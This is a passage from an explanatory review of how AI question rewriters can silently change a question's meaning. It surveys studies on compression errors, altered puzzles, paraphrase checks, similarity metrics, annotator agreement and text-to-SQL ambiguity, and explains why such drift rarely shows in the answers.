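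A second measure weakly supports the explanation. On FiQA, the share of a query's words that also occur in its relevant documents fell from 56.4% to 55.0% after rewriting. At that rate, queries of ten different words would lose about one matching word per seven queries. Kotte describes both analyses as correlational.

The ratio also does not measure meaning. In a collection of clinic web pages, replacing "prepone" with "postpone" would produce an excellent ratio, even though the words have opposite meanings.

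### Familiar content in compressed passages

*When Less is More* (2026) looks more closely at language models' tendency to favor the familiar, but in a different task. It examines context compression, which shortens long passages so that a model can process them faster. One language model, the compressor, turns a passage into a small set of vectors. Another, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the passage word for word from those vectors alone.

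The researchers trained compressors with between 0.6 billion and 90 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tested them for two kinds of error:

- **Replaced facts:** a passage contains a deliberate falsehood, such as that Einstein was born in France. If the reconstruction says Germany, the model's own knowledge has replaced the source.
- **Altered relations:** questions check who did what to whom and which word a qualifier belongs to. "Alice hit Bob" may come back as "Bob hit Alice". The study calls only this second kind "semantic drift", a narrower use of the term than the one here.

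The next table shows results for passages compressed to a quarter of their length. The last two columns give the share of questions answered correctly from the reconstruction. BLEU measures how closely the reconstruction's wording matches the source, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Compressor | BLEU | Facts kept | Relations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.95 | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.94 | 84% | 83% |
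| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.97 | 74% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.94 | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 0.97 | 71% | 64% |

The largest compressors produced the closest wording but also the most errors. One changed a blue-banded bee to a honey bee and described the flower shaking pollen onto the bee. At the strongest compression, to one sixty-fourth, the smallest and largest Qwen3 models each kept 52% of the facts, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept 62%. Medium-sized compressors were therefore the most faithful.

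The study also measured the decoder's uncertainty about each next word of the source. Uncertainty was higher with larger compressors, and higher uncertainty went with more altered relations. This fits the idea that errors arise where the input leaves several phrasings likely.

The study is good evidence that errors tend towards the familiar, but it gives no error rate for question rewriters and no reason to choose a small rewriter. Its decoder receives only vectors, not the passage, so it has to fill gaps from what it learned in training. A rewriter has the whole question in its input and can copy "blue-banded bee" letter by letter. Questions are also short, so nobody needs to compress them to a sixty-fourth of their length. The study applies more directly to a system that compresses a long conversation before rewriting the latest message. The rewriter could then receive "honey bee" from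 the compressed history and copy the mistake into a standalone question.

### Altered versions of famous puzzles

If models favour familiar questions, slight changes to a famous puzzle should reveal that tendency. Researchers have run many such tests, but most record only whether the answer is right, so a wrong answer could mean that the model misread the puzzle or that it solved it badly. The useful studies here are those in which someone read how the model restated the puzzle.

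In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the text that reasoning models write before they answer. One of their puzzles alters a famous problem about rabbits whose numbers grow from month to month, making the rabbits "permanently infertile" so that their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be "temporarily infertile" and solved the famous problem. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Both are rewriting errors, even though no separate rewriter was involved, because the model wrote down a more familiar question and answered that instead.

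Other errors came later, when the model answered the question. The researchers also altered competition mathematics problems, and a judge model checked whether the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning took account of the new conditions. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, they did in 82% of attempts on one set of problems and 71% on another. Even in those attempts, the final answer was right only about half the time. The model had often understood the altered question and then gone back to the familiar solution.

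Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 famous puzzles trivially easy with small edits. In one, two chameleons of different colours both turn the third colour when they meet, and the question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. This is impossible in the original puzzle, which has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. In the edited version, 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. Four annotators checked the solutions for material wrongly carried over from the original puzzles and found it in 76 of GPT-4o's solutions, 38 of those by OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These counts include carried-over solution steps as well as assumptions about the puzzle, so they are higher than the number of misread questions.

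In the same study, the researchers had models change the setting of 64 of the easy puzzles, for instance from chameleons to football fans, and then checked that the logic was intact. Every model tested did better on the changed versions, with o1 rising from 50% to 59%. Common words may help a model understand a problem, as Lu and colleagues found, but a close resemblance to a famous problem can hurt its performance. A rewriter that makes an unusual question more like a well-known one therefore risks making the model's answer worse.

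Newer models still often fail on altered riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off. The models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of versions in which a small edit had removed the trick. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, the horse is no longer needed to explain the dates, but a model may still mention it. The researchers collected only an answer and a one-sentence explanation, so it is unclear whether such a model misread "Monday" or just recalled the famous answer.

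Puzzles are an extreme case, since few users ask a question that differs by one word from a famous one. Questions written in a dialect or a second language would be a more realistic test, but a search found no studies comparing such questions with their rewrites. The closest was *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), in which language models rewrite research abstracts and a classifier then tries to identify the author's native language. This measures how much of a writer's style survives, so if a rewrite changed "prepone" (move to an earlier time) to "postpone", the method could detect the loss of a trace of Indian English but not the reversed meaning.

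## How often rewriting changes a question

There is no single figure for how often rewriting changes a question. A drift rate, meaning the share of rewrites that differ in meaning from the original question, depends on four choices by the people who measure it:

- which questions they sample
- what they tell the rewriter to do
- who judges whether a rewrite is equivalent, and how strictly
- whether they count rewrites that an automatic check rejected

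Suppose a company tests a rewriter on 100 questions. Half are simple, such as "When does the library open?", and half contain several conditions. For half of each group, the company tells the rewriter only to correct spelling and grammar. For the rest, it asks for a clearer and more specific question. A strict judge then finds drift in 20 of the 100 rewrites:

| | Correct spelling and grammar | Make it clearer and more specific |
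|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 0 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Questions with several conditions | 3 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The overall drift rate is 20%, but it is 0% for light corrections of simple questions and 48% for free rewriting of complicated ones. The company could truthfully publish any of these figures. A more lenient judge, who accepts "public library" for "library", finds drift in 12 of the 100 rewrites.

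Now suppose an automatic check rejects 20 of the 100 rewrites, 16 that had drifted and 4 that had not. Of the 80 that remain, 4 have drifted, a rate of 5%. This is the drift rate for the company's users, who never receive the rejected rewrites. A developer who wants to run the same rewriter without the check needs the rate for all 100 rewrites, which is 20%.

### Early measurements

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2019) made one of the few direct measurements of how often rewriting changes a question, in *How to Ask Better Questions?* They built a dataset, MQR, of 427,719 question pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose members edit one another's questions. In one pair, "Spaghetti carbonara, mixing" becomes "How to mix a spaghetti carbonara?" The researchers trained small neural networks to make similar edits, then had two annotators examine the rewrites of 75 ill-formed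 questions, with a third person settling disagreements.

| Version of the question | Correct spelling | Correct grammar | Explicit question | Same meaning as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 41% | 61% | – |
| Grammar correction only | 39% | 56% | 59% | 100% |
| Trained rewriter | 96% | 75% | 100% | 67% |
| Trained rewriter, then grammar correction | 96% | 91% | 100% | 71% |

Grammar correction preserved the meaning of every question because it changed so little. Afterwards, 44% of the questions were still ungrammatical and 41% still weren't explicit questions. A program that returned its input unchanged would also score 100% in the last column, so a preservation rate means little without a measure of how much the rewriting improved the questions.

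The difference between 67% and 71% is about three questions in a sample of 75, which is so small that the true rate for the first rewriter could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 77%. Both rates are also out of date, because these networks made mistakes that a current language model would be unlikely to make. For example, the trained rewriter turned "best way of widening butcherblock countertop?" (butcherblock is made of glued wooden strips) into "What is the best way of widebutcherblock countertop?" The grammar corrector then changed "widebutcherblock" to "widebitcherblock".

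Another version of the rewriter, trained on less data, wrote "How can I widen a butcherblock countertop?", which reads well but no longer asks for the best way. The annotators marked it as different in meaning from the human edit. But they accepted "the best way to expand the countertop of the butcher?", which sounds like a question about a butcher's shop.

Human editors changed the meaning less often. Two annotators compared 100 questions with their human-edited versions, and 92% of their ratings were "equivalent". But Chu and colleagues had already selected pairs that shared most of their nouns and verbs, so the 92% applies only to such pairs. The editors could also read the full post below each question, which the rewriting models did not see.

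The results also depend on which text the rewrites are compared against. All the grammar-corrected questions matched the originals, but only 84% matched the human edits, so about 12 of the 75 human edits must have changed the question. The trained rewriter's score falls from 67% against the originals to 56% against the human edits.

*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) tested systems that answer questions in conversation. It reused questions from recorded conversations between people but let the system supply the answers, which made some later questions invalid. In one conversation, somebody named a band's first song and the next question was "How did it fare?" If the system failed to name the song, "it" referred to nothing.

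The researchers wrote a program that detected such questions and inserted the missing name by rule. They checked 100 conversations by hand. When the program correctly detected an invalid question, its rewrite was correct 68% of the time. The most common fault in the other 32% was bad grammar, as in "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?", so 32% isn't a drift rate. The program detected 72% of the invalid questions, so it correctly repaired about 0.72 × 0.68 = 49% of them.

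### Checks on generated paraphrases

Many of the current figures come from research on whether models answer the same question consistently. Researchers have another model paraphrase test questions, then check the paraphrases so that they don't mistake a changed question for an inconsistent answer. The paraphrasing model has strict instructions and mostly clear questions to work from, so it probably changes the meaning less often than a model that has to interpret a conversation or add search terms.

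In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions about facts and mathematics. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and a smaller model checked whether the two implied each other.

Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, each made up of a question and its paraphrase. They agreed with the automatic checks on 92% of the pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 98% of those from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. If all these pairs had passed the checks, as the researchers' account suggests, the reviewers thought 2% to 8% of the accepted paraphrases changed the question.

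Faghih and colleagues also tried adding a second judge for the mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini alone accepted an average of 8.44 paraphrases per problem. Of these, 7.30 remained when GPT-5 also had to accept them, and 4.37 remained when GPT-5.4-mini was the second judge. GPT-5 thus rejected about 14% of the paraphrases that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, and GPT-5.4-mini rejected about 48%. People had disputed only about 8%, so GPT-5.4-mini must have rejected many paraphrases that people would accept. These percentages exclude the candidates that GPT-4.1-mini had rejected.

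*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes a similar process, except that GPT-4.1-mini writes the paraphrases and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judge them. This design is sounder because a model that misreads a question while paraphrasing it may misread it the same way when judging the paraphrase.

Drift can be far more common with other methods of paraphrasing. *Say It Another Way* (2025) uses automatic paraphrases to audit language models. Across ten groups of these paraphrases, the share with errors in meaning ranged from 0% to 53%, so an average would depend mostly on how many paraphrases came from each group.

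*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to judge whether paraphrased reasoning texts were equivalent to the originals, with 100 texts from each subject. It judged 98% equivalent in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. These texts are worked solutions, and a solution can often keep its meaning despite a loosely worded step, whereas the meaning of a short question may depend on a single word.

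To collect training examples, *WeFair* started with pairs of searches that users had typed consecutively. Simple rules removed about half of the pairs, and panels of three language models rejected about two thirds of the rest. This rejection rate isn't a drift rate either, because the panels rejected pairs not only when the user had changed the subject, but also when the second search added nothing useful or the context didn't support the addition.

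### Preservation without a direct measurement

Some papers rely on paraphrases that nobody has directly checked for changes in meaning. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used GPT-4o mini to produce 264,761 paraphrases of multiple-choice questions. Most of the 34 models they tested did worse on the paraphrases, and the researchers concluded that the models handle rewording poorly. That conclusion holds only if the paraphrases preserved the meaning of the questions.

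The prompt asked for paraphrases "preserving the original meaning and avoiding negations". Both instructions are hard to follow at once for a question such as "Which of these animals is not a mammal?". A model could write "Which of these animals falls outside the mammals?", but it could also drop the "not" and reverse the meaning.

Lunardi and colleagues found that models gave a growing number of different answers as more paraphrases of a question were added. They take this as a sign that the paraphrases varied in wording while keeping enough of the meaning. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of different answers, whatever the paraphrase says. They also found the same average accuracy, 54%, on the first and fifth paraphrases. This suggests that neither was much worse than the other, but both could have drifted from the original meaning equally often. The researchers call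 for manual checks in future work.

*Rewrite What Matters* reports that more than 95% of 2,750 rewritten questions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the original, and treats this as evidence that they kept its meaning. The strength of that evidence depends on how well cosine similarity detects changes in meaning.

### How similarity scores treat a missing "not"

Take the question "Which vaccines are safe in pregnancy?" and two possible rewrites:

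- **Opposite meaning:** "Which vaccines are not safe in pregnancy?"
- **Nearly the same meaning:** "What immunisations can expectant mothers safely have?"

The original and the first rewrite share six of the seven different words they contain, an overlap of 86%. The second rewrite shares no words with the original. A measure based on shared words therefore scores the first rewrite much higher, even though it is the one that could harm someone.

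Filters that remove near-copies can also hide changes in meaning. Faghih and colleagues divide the number of shared words by the length of the shorter question, which here gives 6 / 6 = 100%. Their filter would discard the first rewrite as too similar before any judge looked at its meaning. This does no harm in their study, but we can learn little from the surviving paraphrases about how often a model drops or adds a "not" in an otherwise copied question.

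Word overlap with a human rewrite can be just as misleading, because it mostly rewards making the same changes as the human editor. Chu and colleagues compared each version with the human edit using BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The original questions scored 5.9, grammar correction 13.1, the trained rewriter 23.6, and the rewriter followed by grammar correction 26.3. Both methods that used the rewriter changed meanings, yet they scored higher than grammar correction alone, which changed none.

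Embeddings are meant to capture meaning rather than wording, but they have a related weakness. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Imagine an embedding with only four numbers, for vaccines, pregnancy, safety and negation. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers without such neat labels, but the arithmetic is the same:

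- Original question: (3, 3, 3, 0)
- Question with "not": (3, 3, 3, 1)
- Cosine similarity: 27 / (√27 × √28) = 0.98

The two questions differ only in one small component, so the score is close to 1 and would pass a threshold of 0.9. The NevIR results show that real embeddings have this weakness too. The similarity figure in *Rewrite What Matters* is therefore good evidence that the rewrites stayed on topic, but weak evidence that they kept every "not", number and condition.

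A language model may treat two texts differently even when their embeddings are very similar. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compared reworded instructions whose embeddings had similarities of 0.92 to 0.95. Agreement in models' verdicts under these instructions ranged from no better than chance to fairly strong, and it didn't increase with similarity.

### Two-way entailment

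An entailment model labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two sentences are equivalent only if each follows from the other, so researchers run the model once in each direction. "This is a free museum that opens on Mondays" implies "This museum opens on Mondays", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two aren't equivalent. The method should also catch a missing "not", because the two sentences would contradict each other.

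These models learn mainly from statements, whereas entailment between questions concerns their complete answers. A model given two questions therefore has to apply what it learned to a different kind of text. Turning both questions into statements first partly avoids this problem, but that step is another rewrite and can introduce its own errors.

Entailment models also make more mistakes than large language models on ordinary sentences. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) compared the two methods on 400 sentences from dialogue that people had labelled. The entailment approach classified about 85% of them correctly, and GPT-4 about 98%. The gap may be different for questions.

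### Language models as judges

A language model is the most flexible automatic judge because it can follow a full instruction about what counts as a change, but the wording of that instruction affects its verdicts. Subasic and colleagues gave five models several versions of the same judging task. When a model received the same instruction five times, its verdicts had an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rewording the instruction lowered the average score to 0.39 for judging whether two texts had the same content. People who received reworded instructions still reached 0.80, though on other judging tasks in the study.

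A drift rate from one model and one instruction is therefore less certain than its reported precision implies. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, aren't the strongest available in late 2026, so newer judges may be more consistent.

Judges can also be too strict, or strict in ways people didn't anticipate. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna check the negated questions in their benchmark, and it rejected some of those with "never" because the word adds a claim about time. This objection is reasonable, since the added claim can change which answers are correct. Valladolid is a correct answer to "Which city is not the capital of Spain?" but not to "Which city was never the capital of Spain?", because it was briefly the capital in the early 1600s. Whether this counts as drift depends on whether the person asking has past capitals in mind.

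### Why people disagree

People are the usual standard for testing automatic judges, but they don't always agree with one another. In the MQR study, the two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for equivalence. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References* (2023), Oh, Go and colleagues had two annotators decide whether paraphrases by older OpenAI models had the "same meaning" as the original questions. The annotators accepted 79% of the paraphrases by GPT-3 without examples, 83% by GPT-3 with examples and 93% by ChatGPT. Each figure comes from 50 pairs, and the agreement score between the annotators was only 0.24.

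Oh and colleagues don't name their agreement statistic. On average, the annotators rated 85% of the pairs "same", and two people who did so at random would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. If the statistic is also a kappa, its value of 0.24 therefore corresponds to about 81% observed agreement. The annotators would have disagreed on about 29 of the 150 pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in about 8. The same calculation for MQR gives about two disagreements in 100 pairs.

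The high share of equivalent pairs can't explain the gap in kappa, because that share was even higher in MQR. Kappa can be low when nearly all pairs belong to one category, since chance agreement is then high.

Oh and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the annotators' different standards, and the results show signs of this. The annotators rated slightly more of the paraphrases that GPT-3 wrote without examples as "same meaning" than as "same answer". At least some paraphrases must therefore have received the first rating without the second, which is inconsistent if equivalent questions must have the same answers. Chu and colleagues gave their annotators sample pairs with the correct labels. One pair, "How to add a lightbox?" and "How to add a lightbox to class mix?", was labeled as not equivalent.

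The kind of text probably matters as well. When a human edit adds the words "to class mix", the addition is obvious. The paraphrases in the 2023 study were looser, perhaps because the prompt called for 20 versions of each question. Its sample paraphrases of "What is this software found useful for?" include "What are the benefits of this software?" and "What does this software excel at?" Reasonable people could disagree about whether either one keeps the original meaning. No study has separated the effect of the instructions from that of the text.

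Detailed rules should help annotators decide whether a rewrite changed a question's meaning. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers compared sentences with their paraphrases. They had to report a change of meaning for differences such as a flipped negation, a different number, a missing name, a reversed comparison or a swapped subject and object, but not for a difference in style alone. These rules cover several forms of semantic drift that annotators would have to judge for themselves if they were asked only whether two sentences have the "same meaning".

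Rules can't always settle whether a rewrite changes the meaning. In *Say It Another Way*, a paraphrase changed "classes weren't the issue" to "lectures weren't the difficulty". Only one of the two annotators marked this as a change of meaning. That annotator was right in principle, because a lecture is only one kind of class, but most readers would draw the same conclusion from either version.

### Rates for current search rewriters

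The nearest thing to a drift rate for current models comes from short-video search. *WeFair* reports how often rewriters added unsupported details, and how often they made a change that the user's history supported but the user didn't want. It also reports how often they left a query alone when they should have:

| Rewriter | Unsupported details | Unwanted change with support in the history | Correctly left unchanged |
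|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8% | 4.2% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.7% | 4.3% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 1.8% | 5.1% | 40% |
| AWHCP-2B | 7.3% | 14.9% | 4% |
| WeWrite-2B | 6.4% | 16.5% | 10% |

The two kinds of error don't overlap, so they total about 5% for Gemini and 23% for WeWrite-2B. The last two rewriters are small models specially trained for search. They rewrote nearly every query, including those that needed no change, so they had more chances to make errors.

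These rates can't be used as estimates for a chatbot. The inputs are search phrases of a few words, often with no negation or condition to lose, and the rewriter also has the user's history, which can lead it to add things. The definitions focus on what a rewriter adds or changes, so it's unclear whether they would count an omission.

### What nobody has counted

For current models that rewrite full questions, there is no reliable estimate of how often they:

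- drop a negation or an exclusion
- drop a date, quantity or other condition from an ordinary chatbot question
- invent a detail or insert a false premise
- narrow or broaden the scope without adding an obvious detail
- settle an open choice
- replace dialect or unusual wording with a common phrase that means something else

Related results don't measure how often rewriting changes a question's meaning. The text-to-SQL experiments by Xu and colleagues show that rewriting long requests loses requirements, but they measure wrong query results. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* reports a drop in search scores for financial questions, but that drop includes rewrites that kept the meaning. The share of wrong answers that come from rewriting is also different from the share of rewrites that change the question.

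Rare forms of drift are hard to count in a general sample. Suppose 3% of questions contain a negation and a rewriter drops 2% of those negations. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 30 negated ones, and the rewriter would most likely preserve the negation in all of them. But finding no errors in 30 cases is also compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. To measure the rate properly, researchers would have to collect perhaps 1,000 negated questions. This rewriter would drop the negation in about 20 of them.

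Across all questions, the same rewriter would drop a negation in 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.06% of cases. In a service that handled 100 million questions a day, roughly as many as WeChat's video search receives, it would reverse the meaning of 60,000 questions a day.

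## Why the answer rarely shows that the question changed

An answer is usually the only evidence a user has of which question the system answered. The argument that semantic drift stays hidden rests on four premises:

1. The user sees the answer but not the rewrite.
2. A drifted question often gets the same answer as the original.
3. When the answer differs, it still looks plausible.
4. Developers and researchers often score only the answer, so their tests miss the drift too.

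Some invented numbers show how the first three combine. Suppose a rewriter changes the meaning of 100 questions:

| Stage | Share that remains | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| The rewrite has drifted | – | 100 |
| The answer differs from the one the original question would have received | 40% | 40 |
| The user finds the answer odd | 25% | 10 |
| The user complains rather than giving up | 50% | 5 |
| Someone traces the complaint to the rewrite | 20% | 1 |

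Of the 100 users, 60 lose nothing and 30 leave believing a wrong answer. A company that counted complaints would find only 5 of the 40 problems. Complaints can be this rare without any one share being extreme, because the shares multiply. If the answer differed in 80% of cases instead of 40%, there would still be only 10 complaints and 2 correct diagnoses.

No study has measured all these shares for one system. The evidence varies a good deal from premise to premise, and the second premise depends heavily on what kind of system answers the question.

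### What the user can see

The first premise depends mostly on product design, and it holds for most of the products described so far. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a partial exception because it lets users see the query, but they have to open it and compare it with their question.

In conversation, a listener's reply often reveals a misunderstanding, and the speaker can then correct it. Linguists call this repair. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites anthropologist Lucy Suchman's 1987 work for the point that unequal access to information obstructs repair. A hidden rewrite creates that inequality because the system has both versions of the question, while the user has only the original.

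Developers can notice a changed question more easily than users can. *Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering* lists "traceability" as an advantage of a separate rewriter. The answering model works from the rewrite, so a developer can read it to tell whether the system misread the question or answered it badly. This only helps developers who save the rewrites and read them.

### Right answers to incomplete questions

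Vakulenko, Longpre and colleagues (2020), in *A Wrong Answer or a Wrong Question?*, introduced a method for finding out whether a wrong answer comes from a wrong question. They took follow-up questions from conversations and gave the same answering system three versions of each: the original without its conversation, a rewrite by a model, and a rewrite by a person. The pattern of right and wrong answers then points to the likely source of an error:

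- If the human rewrite gets a wrong answer, the fault lies in the answering.
- If the human rewrite gets the right answer and the model's rewrite doesn't, the fault probably lies in the rewriting.
- If the original also gets the right answer, the system didn't need a rewrite.

The experiments used the same two settings as *Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering*. The first was reading comprehension, where the system marks the answer in a given Wikipedia passage. This setting used 5,571 questions from CANARD, and the strictest scoring accepted only an exact match. The second was passage search, which used 173 questions from a 2019 conversational search competition. There, an answer counted as correct if the first passage returned was relevant.

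Adding up the published counts gives these shares of correct answers:

| Version of the question | Reading comprehension | Passage search |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without the conversation | 42% | 32% |
| Model rewrite | 43% | 61% |
| Human rewrite | 45% | 71% |

In reading comprehension, a rewriter that returned every question unchanged would have scored less than four points below a person. Someone who looked only at the answers could easily have concluded that the rewriter worked.

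Many of the questions were too hard for the system in any version, and some needed no rewriting. Vakulenko and colleagues therefore did a separate analysis of the questions that the human annotators had changed and that the system could answer in the human version. In reading comprehension, the system also answered 1,695 of these 2,196 questions (77%) correctly in their original form. In passage search, it did so for 18 of 85 (21%).

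The number of possible answers explains much of this difference. A model asked only "When?" will almost certainly answer correctly if it has one passage with a single date in it, but it has almost no chance with 38 million passages. The researchers also suspect that the reading model had learned shortcuts, such as where in an article an answer is likely to be. For 301 questions, the model answered the incomplete original correctly and the complete human rewrite incorrectly. This supports their suspicion, because it is hard to explain if the model was relying on the question.

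By this method, 55% of the reading questions failed because of the answering and 5% because of the rewriting. For passage search, the figures were 29% and 11%. The 5% and 11% are not drift rates, because the method counts a rewriting error only if it spoils an answer the system would otherwise have got right. If a rewrite drifts but the system still answers correctly, the method counts a success. If the system couldn't have answered the question anyway, the method counts an answering error, even if the rewrite drifted.

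### Similar questions and similar answers

The same study measured how closely answers follow changes in the question. For each question, the researchers calculated what share of the words in the human rewrite also appeared in the model's rewrite. They then compared the answers that the two rewrites produced, using shared words for reading comprehension and shared passages among the first 1,000 for passage search. These comparisons did not take into account whether the answers were correct.

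The correlation between question similarity and answer similarity was 0.31 in reading comprehension and 0.77 in passage search. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that the two measures have in common, here about 10% and 59%. In reading comprehension, then, the change in an answer was very weak evidence of how much the question's wording had changed.

These correlations concern wording, not meaning. In one conversation, a person rewrote "What are some ways to avoid injury?" as a question about sports injuries. The original question is broader, but searching with it still found the right passage because of what the collection happened to contain. In another conversation, the search for "What is the functionalist theory?" worked without the words "in sociology", but leaving "sociology" out of a different question produced an irrelevant passage. A developer who tried only the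 functionalist question would think the omission was safe.

The rewriter in these experiments was based on GPT-2 and the answering models on BERT. Current models make much better use of a question, so the 77% figure is out of date. But it is still true that when there are few candidate answers, many different questions have the same answer, which is the reason behind the figure.

Search can also hide drift for other reasons. Nearly half of the financial questions in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* kept roughly the same search score after rewriting. A search model that ignores "not" finds mostly the same pages for a question and its opposite, so a rewriter that drops "not" may not change the results.

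### Familiar solutions to changed tasks

Models often solve the familiar version of a slightly altered puzzle, and they do the same with programming tasks. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 exercises from the programming practice website LeetCode and edited their descriptions in up to ten steps. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote 11,853 programs. The researchers ran each program on the tests for the original exercise, so a pass means the program still solved the original task.

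| Edit | Passed the original tests | Passed with the function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words, 10% at each step | 85% | 65% |
| Replacing an ordinary word with obscure jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Flipping a key word, such as "max" to "min" | 46% | 34% |

The models failed about 8% to 15% of the exercises even without edits, and deleting much of the description barely raised that rate. They could often recognize the exercise from the name of the function they had to write, and did worse when a neutral name replaced it. The paper reports deletions of up to 90% of the text, but it also describes each step as deleting 10% of what remained, which would leave about 35% after ten steps.

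The flipped words are the most relevant to semantic drift. A program that passes the original tests after "max" has become "min" has probably solved the original task instead of the one now described, although some flips may not have changed the expected output. The change affected the other 54% in some way, but the researchers wrote no tests for the new tasks, so we don't know how many of those programs were correct.

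Ignoring the jargon was sometimes reasonable. One exercise asks for the number of segments in a text and defines a segment as an unbroken run of characters other than spaces. When "characters" became "phonemes", the speech sounds of a language, the models still split the text at spaces. Since written text contains no phonemes, a person might well have done the same.

Ismailov and Asanova also compared the reasoning models' explanations for the edited exercises with their explanations for the unedited ones. More than half of the explanations that had changed substantially came with code that still passed the original tests. A model could mention morphemes or phonemes in its explanation and then write the usual program, so an explanation that repeats the question's wording doesn't prove that the model answered that question.

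This habit can hide a rewriter's mistake in two ways. If the rewriter changes "maximum" to "minimum" in a famous exercise, the answering model may solve the maximum version anyway, and the two errors cancel out. But if the user wanted the minimum and the rewriter changed it to the familiar maximum, nothing in the next step corrects the error, and the user gets a well-written program that runs normally but finds the maximum.

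The study covers 50 programming exercises and models from 2025. As with the puzzles, the percentages probably overstate the effect for ordinary questions.

### Plausible numbers

Database questions are the clearest examples of the third premise, since the answer is often a single number. Xu and colleagues point out that a failed query is safe for an analyst who doesn't read SQL, because the error is visible, but a query that runs and returns a believable number for a different question is dangerous.

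One question in the BIRD benchmark asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with the partner bank AB. The benchmark's reference answer is 2,260 because it counts an account again for every matching transaction. Counting each account once gives 55. Someone who knew the region's banking might notice that one of these numbers must be wrong, but a new analyst would have no reason to doubt either.

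Experts can overlook such choices too. An influential economics study reported that the economies of countries with high public debt shrank by 0.1% a year on average. The study averaged growth within each country first, so a country with a single high-debt year counted as much as one with many. With corrected data and equal weight for every year, average growth was 2.2%.

Models often make these choices without mentioning them. The researchers also gave their four models the 204 open requests without specifying an interpretation, and asked them to state any assumption and provide SQL for the alternatives. When a model could compute both interpretations, it returned both in only 15% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. Their answers mentioned that there was a choice in 38% to 70% of all cases. A model that had missed an interpretation could usually compute it when asked for it directly,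 so lack of ability wasn't the main reason for the omissions.

The models received the requests unchanged, so they made these choices while answering. The result would look the same if a rewriter had made the choice. Suppose it turned the bank question into "How many transactions with bank AB did accounts in North Bohemia make?" The answering model would return 2,260, the correct answer to that question. The user would see the same number as before, with even less chance of a warning, because the answering model would no longer receive an open question that it could flag.

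When responses included the model's interpretation of the question, it matched the SQL in 99% to 100% of them. But the interpretation describes only the rewritten question, so the user still has to notice the difference between "transactions" and "accounts" to see that the original question meant something else.

People may notice such differences without minding them much. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants rated the usefulness of a chatbot's responses, some of which violated one of the user's requirements. The faulty responses scored 0.35 points lower than the correct ones, while average ratings were about 5.5. The difference was statistically significant, so participants noticed at least some of the violations, but a company relying on user ratings could easily miss a drop of that size.

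### Evaluations that miss the change

Developers may miss the change too, because many evaluations don't detect it. Standard text-to-SQL benchmarks compare each answer with one reference answer, even if the question allows two. Xu and colleagues constructed a valid alternative for 664 open questions in BIRD, and the alternative led to a different answer for 156 of them.

They asked four models 137 questions of this kind, and two authors confirmed that both interpretations were valid for 79 of them. Of the four models' 316 answers to those 79 questions, 80 (25%) matched BIRD's references. Another 99 matched the other interpretation, so accepting both raised the score for the same answers to 179, or 57%. The 79 questions were deliberately selected, so the figures don't mean that BIRD marks a third of all answers unfairly.

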